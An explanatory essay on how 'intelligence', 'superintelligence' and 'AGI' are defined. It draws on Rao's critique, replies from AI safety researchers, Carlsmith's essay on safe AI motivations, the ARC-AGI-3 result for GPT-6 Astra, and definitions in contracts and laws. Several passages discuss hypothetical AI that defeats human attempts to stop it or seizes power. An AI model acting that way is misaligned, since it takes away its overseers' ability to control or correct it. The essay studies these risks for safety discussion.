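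He argues that talk of a superhuman mind makes sense only if the machine has conscious experience, or, as philosophers put it, if there is something it is like to be that machine. He allows, for the sake of argument, that a computer could have such experience. He imagines replacing a salamander's neurons one by one with silicon circuits and sees no clear reason why its experience must disappear. But he denies that GPT-3 had any, because it learned from text rather than from a world in which it had a place and a body. He thinks a robot that learned by moving around might be different, but that a superhuman version worth fearing is about as likely as ghosts.

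Rao is right that a trend in one measurement doesn't show that every human trait is growing with it. But the timetable isn't a good comparison for a capable machine. In a LessWrong discussion of *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, one reader notes that if roadworks force a diversion, the timetable is wrong and can't correct itself. A planner that noticed the roadworks and found another route would do something the timetable can't, whether or not it experienced anything.

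Other readers objected that common fears about AI have little to do with consciousness. One wanted to ask Rao why a machine can be better than anyone at chess but not at politics, war or conquest. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that even if a powerful AI needs a robot body to learn, people can build robots. He also expects that machines will one day be able to run essentially the same algorithms as the mathematician John von Neumann's brain, but a hundred times faster, and copy themselves at will. Such a machine would work much as a human brain does, so Rao couldn't easily dismiss it as an incoherent projection.

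In his answer to Byrnes, which doesn't depend on consciousness, Rao doubts that a hundred times more computation would make a machine a hundred times better at getting things done, because the world is too hard to predict and control. He suspects that the benefit levels off near the human level, which may be partly why evolution hasn't produced anything smarter.

This is a much better objection because it is about what machines will be able to do, but the evidence for it is thin. Evolution favours whatever leaves more offspring, and a bigger brain needs more food and makes birth more dangerous, so brains could have stopped growing long before extra thinking stopped being useful. Even if the benefit of extra computation levels off, that might happen far above the human level.

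### What needs likeness and what needs only capability

One of Rao's critics said that AI safety researchers could explain their concerns in detail without using the word "intelligence". Another reader asked for such an explanation, and added that replacing the word with an even bigger undefined abstraction wouldn't count.

*Characterizing the superintelligence which we are concerned about* argues that what matters is whether an AI can outwit us when its goals conflict with ours. People might also mean human-like thought, consciousness, self-improvement or superiority in every area by superintelligence, but the paper concludes that none of these is essential. A machine that turned the solar system into paperclips despite our best efforts to stop it would have outwitted us, even if it couldn't make a cheesecake or understand Benny Hill's comedy. An airport train doesn't outwit you when it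 takes you to the wrong terminal, even though it defeats your wishes.

"Outwit" also sounds like a synonym for "be more intelligent than", so it needs replacing. The concern is that a machine might predict what people will do to stop it and choose actions that succeed anyway. This describes what the machine does and doesn't require it to resemble a brain.

Other claims about powerful AI do depend on likeness:

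| Claim about a machine | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| It could defeat our attempts to stop it | It has a conflicting goal, and plans well enough in the areas that matter |
| It could speed up AI research | It is good at AI research |
| It could replace most workers | It does their jobs well enough and cheaply enough |
| It feels pain | It shares with us whatever produces pain, which may or may not require a brain |
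| We can predict it by imagining ourselves in its place | Its motives and reasoning are like ours |
| It is a continuation of a particular person | It reproduces that person's mind closely |

It is harder to say whether an AI must resemble humans to be safe. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current training methods will give AI systems a complicated mix of strange drives, and that a very powerful system with such drives would be catastrophic. If they are right, a safe AI would need values very similar to human ones.

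Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, answers that this depends on what the AI is for. He largely accepts the argument when it is applied to a system that reshapes the world in pursuit of its own long-term goals, since small differences between its goals and ours could have enormous effects. But he thinks people should aim for systems that follow instructions and refuse to seize power. Such a system's reasons for refusing could be quite alien, as long as it refused whenever it had a real opportunity to seize power. He compares it to an image classifier, which can be reliable enough to use even though it makes some mistakes no person would.

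The comparison is only partly reassuring. A classifier that mislabels one picture in a million is still very useful, but a single failure to refuse by a powerful enough system could be a disaster. Carlsmith, who wrote the essay shortly before joining Anthropic, admits that strange motives are harder to predict in new situations, and he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives in machines smarter than we are. So likeness to people may make a machine safer by making it easier to predict. But he means likeness in overall behavior, and he says the underlying mechanisms can differ.

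### Is GPT-6 Astra an AGI?

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3", the test made up of small games without instructions. ARC Prize, which runs the test, confirmed a near-perfect score with one of its two harnesses, but said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. According to the Spanish newspaper Expansión, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI companies' claims, disputed that Astra was AGI.

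They could agree about every score and still give different answers, because different definitions of AGI require different evidence:

| Definition | Evidence that would count | What the ARC-AGI-3 result adds |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter: better than people at most economically valuable work | Performance in real jobs, with little supervision | Indirect evidence at most |
| Chollet's: efficient learning of new skills | Few attempts needed on unfamiliar tasks, after allowing for earlier training | Direct evidence for one kind of task |
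| Hendrycks and colleagues': the ten abilities of a well-educated adult | A score on each ability, including long-term memory | Some evidence about reasoning |
| The brain definition | Comparison of the model's inner workings with a brain's | Almost none |

OpenAI's announcement emphasised a test of learning, although its charter defines AGI by the work a system can do. ARC Prize's test follows Chollet's approach, but one collection of games covers only a small part of what people can learn. Marcus co-wrote the ten-ability definition. If he had that definition in mind, even a perfect score in the games would leave most of the ten abilities untested.

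If everyone stopped using the term "AGI", they could still disagree about how well Astra would do in a job that lasts months, or how much its training on similar games helped. These questions are worth arguing about, and more tests could help answer them. Which harness gives the right score depends partly on whether the word "Astra" means the model alone or the model together with the software that preserves its reasoning.

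People sometimes accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts in cases like this. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who argues that people redefine "real intelligence" whenever a machine does something that once seemed uniquely human. The accusation is fair if a sceptic accepted a test beforehand and rejected it only after a machine passed, but not if the sceptic always used "intelligence" to mean something the test doesn't measure. Sceptics and enthusiasts could make it clear which has happened by saying in advance which results would change their minds.

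### Definitions in contracts, laws and public statements

A dispute about a word can matter even when nobody disagrees about anything else. Chalmers gives laws, promises and contracts as examples. In a Monty Python sketch, a man pays five pounds for an argument and complains that he is getting only contradiction. Whether he has received what he paid for depends on what counts as an argument.

Microsoft and OpenAI have a similar problem with far more money at stake. Scientific American reports that, under the agreement they updated in October 2025, Microsoft keeps special access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI declares that it has reached AGI. A panel of experts must verify the declaration. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

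That is an outcome definition, so the panel could apply it without looking inside the machine. But "most" is ambiguous. Suppose a system outperforms people in jobs that account for 60 percent of all wages but only 40 percent of all hours worked. It has reached AGI only if the panel measures work by wages rather than hours.

The United States defence act for the 2019 fiscal year lists five things that the term "artificial intelligence" includes, rather than choosing a single definition. One, close to the brain definition, covers systems "designed to think or act like a human, including cognitive architectures and neural networks". Another covers systems designed to act rationally, and a third covers systems that can learn from experience. A system has to fit only one description, so Deep Blue could qualify as a rational system even though it doesn't think like a person. The act also treats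 neural networks as an example of human-like design, which Wang does not.

A list like this is enough for a law that only has to specify which systems it covers, but not for a law about machines more intelligent than people, which would require comparing the two. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 defines AI without mentioning human thought, as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set.

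The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. It defines superintelligence by comparison with people, as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". If intelligence meant functioning like a human brain, a superintelligence would have to be more like a human brain than a human brain is, and the prohibition would apply to nothing. But the statement's own wording might leave out some dangerous machines. An AI that was far better than people at hacking, persuasion and planning, but worse at a large share of other mental tasks, would not count as a superintelligence, although it might be able to defeat our attempts to stop it.
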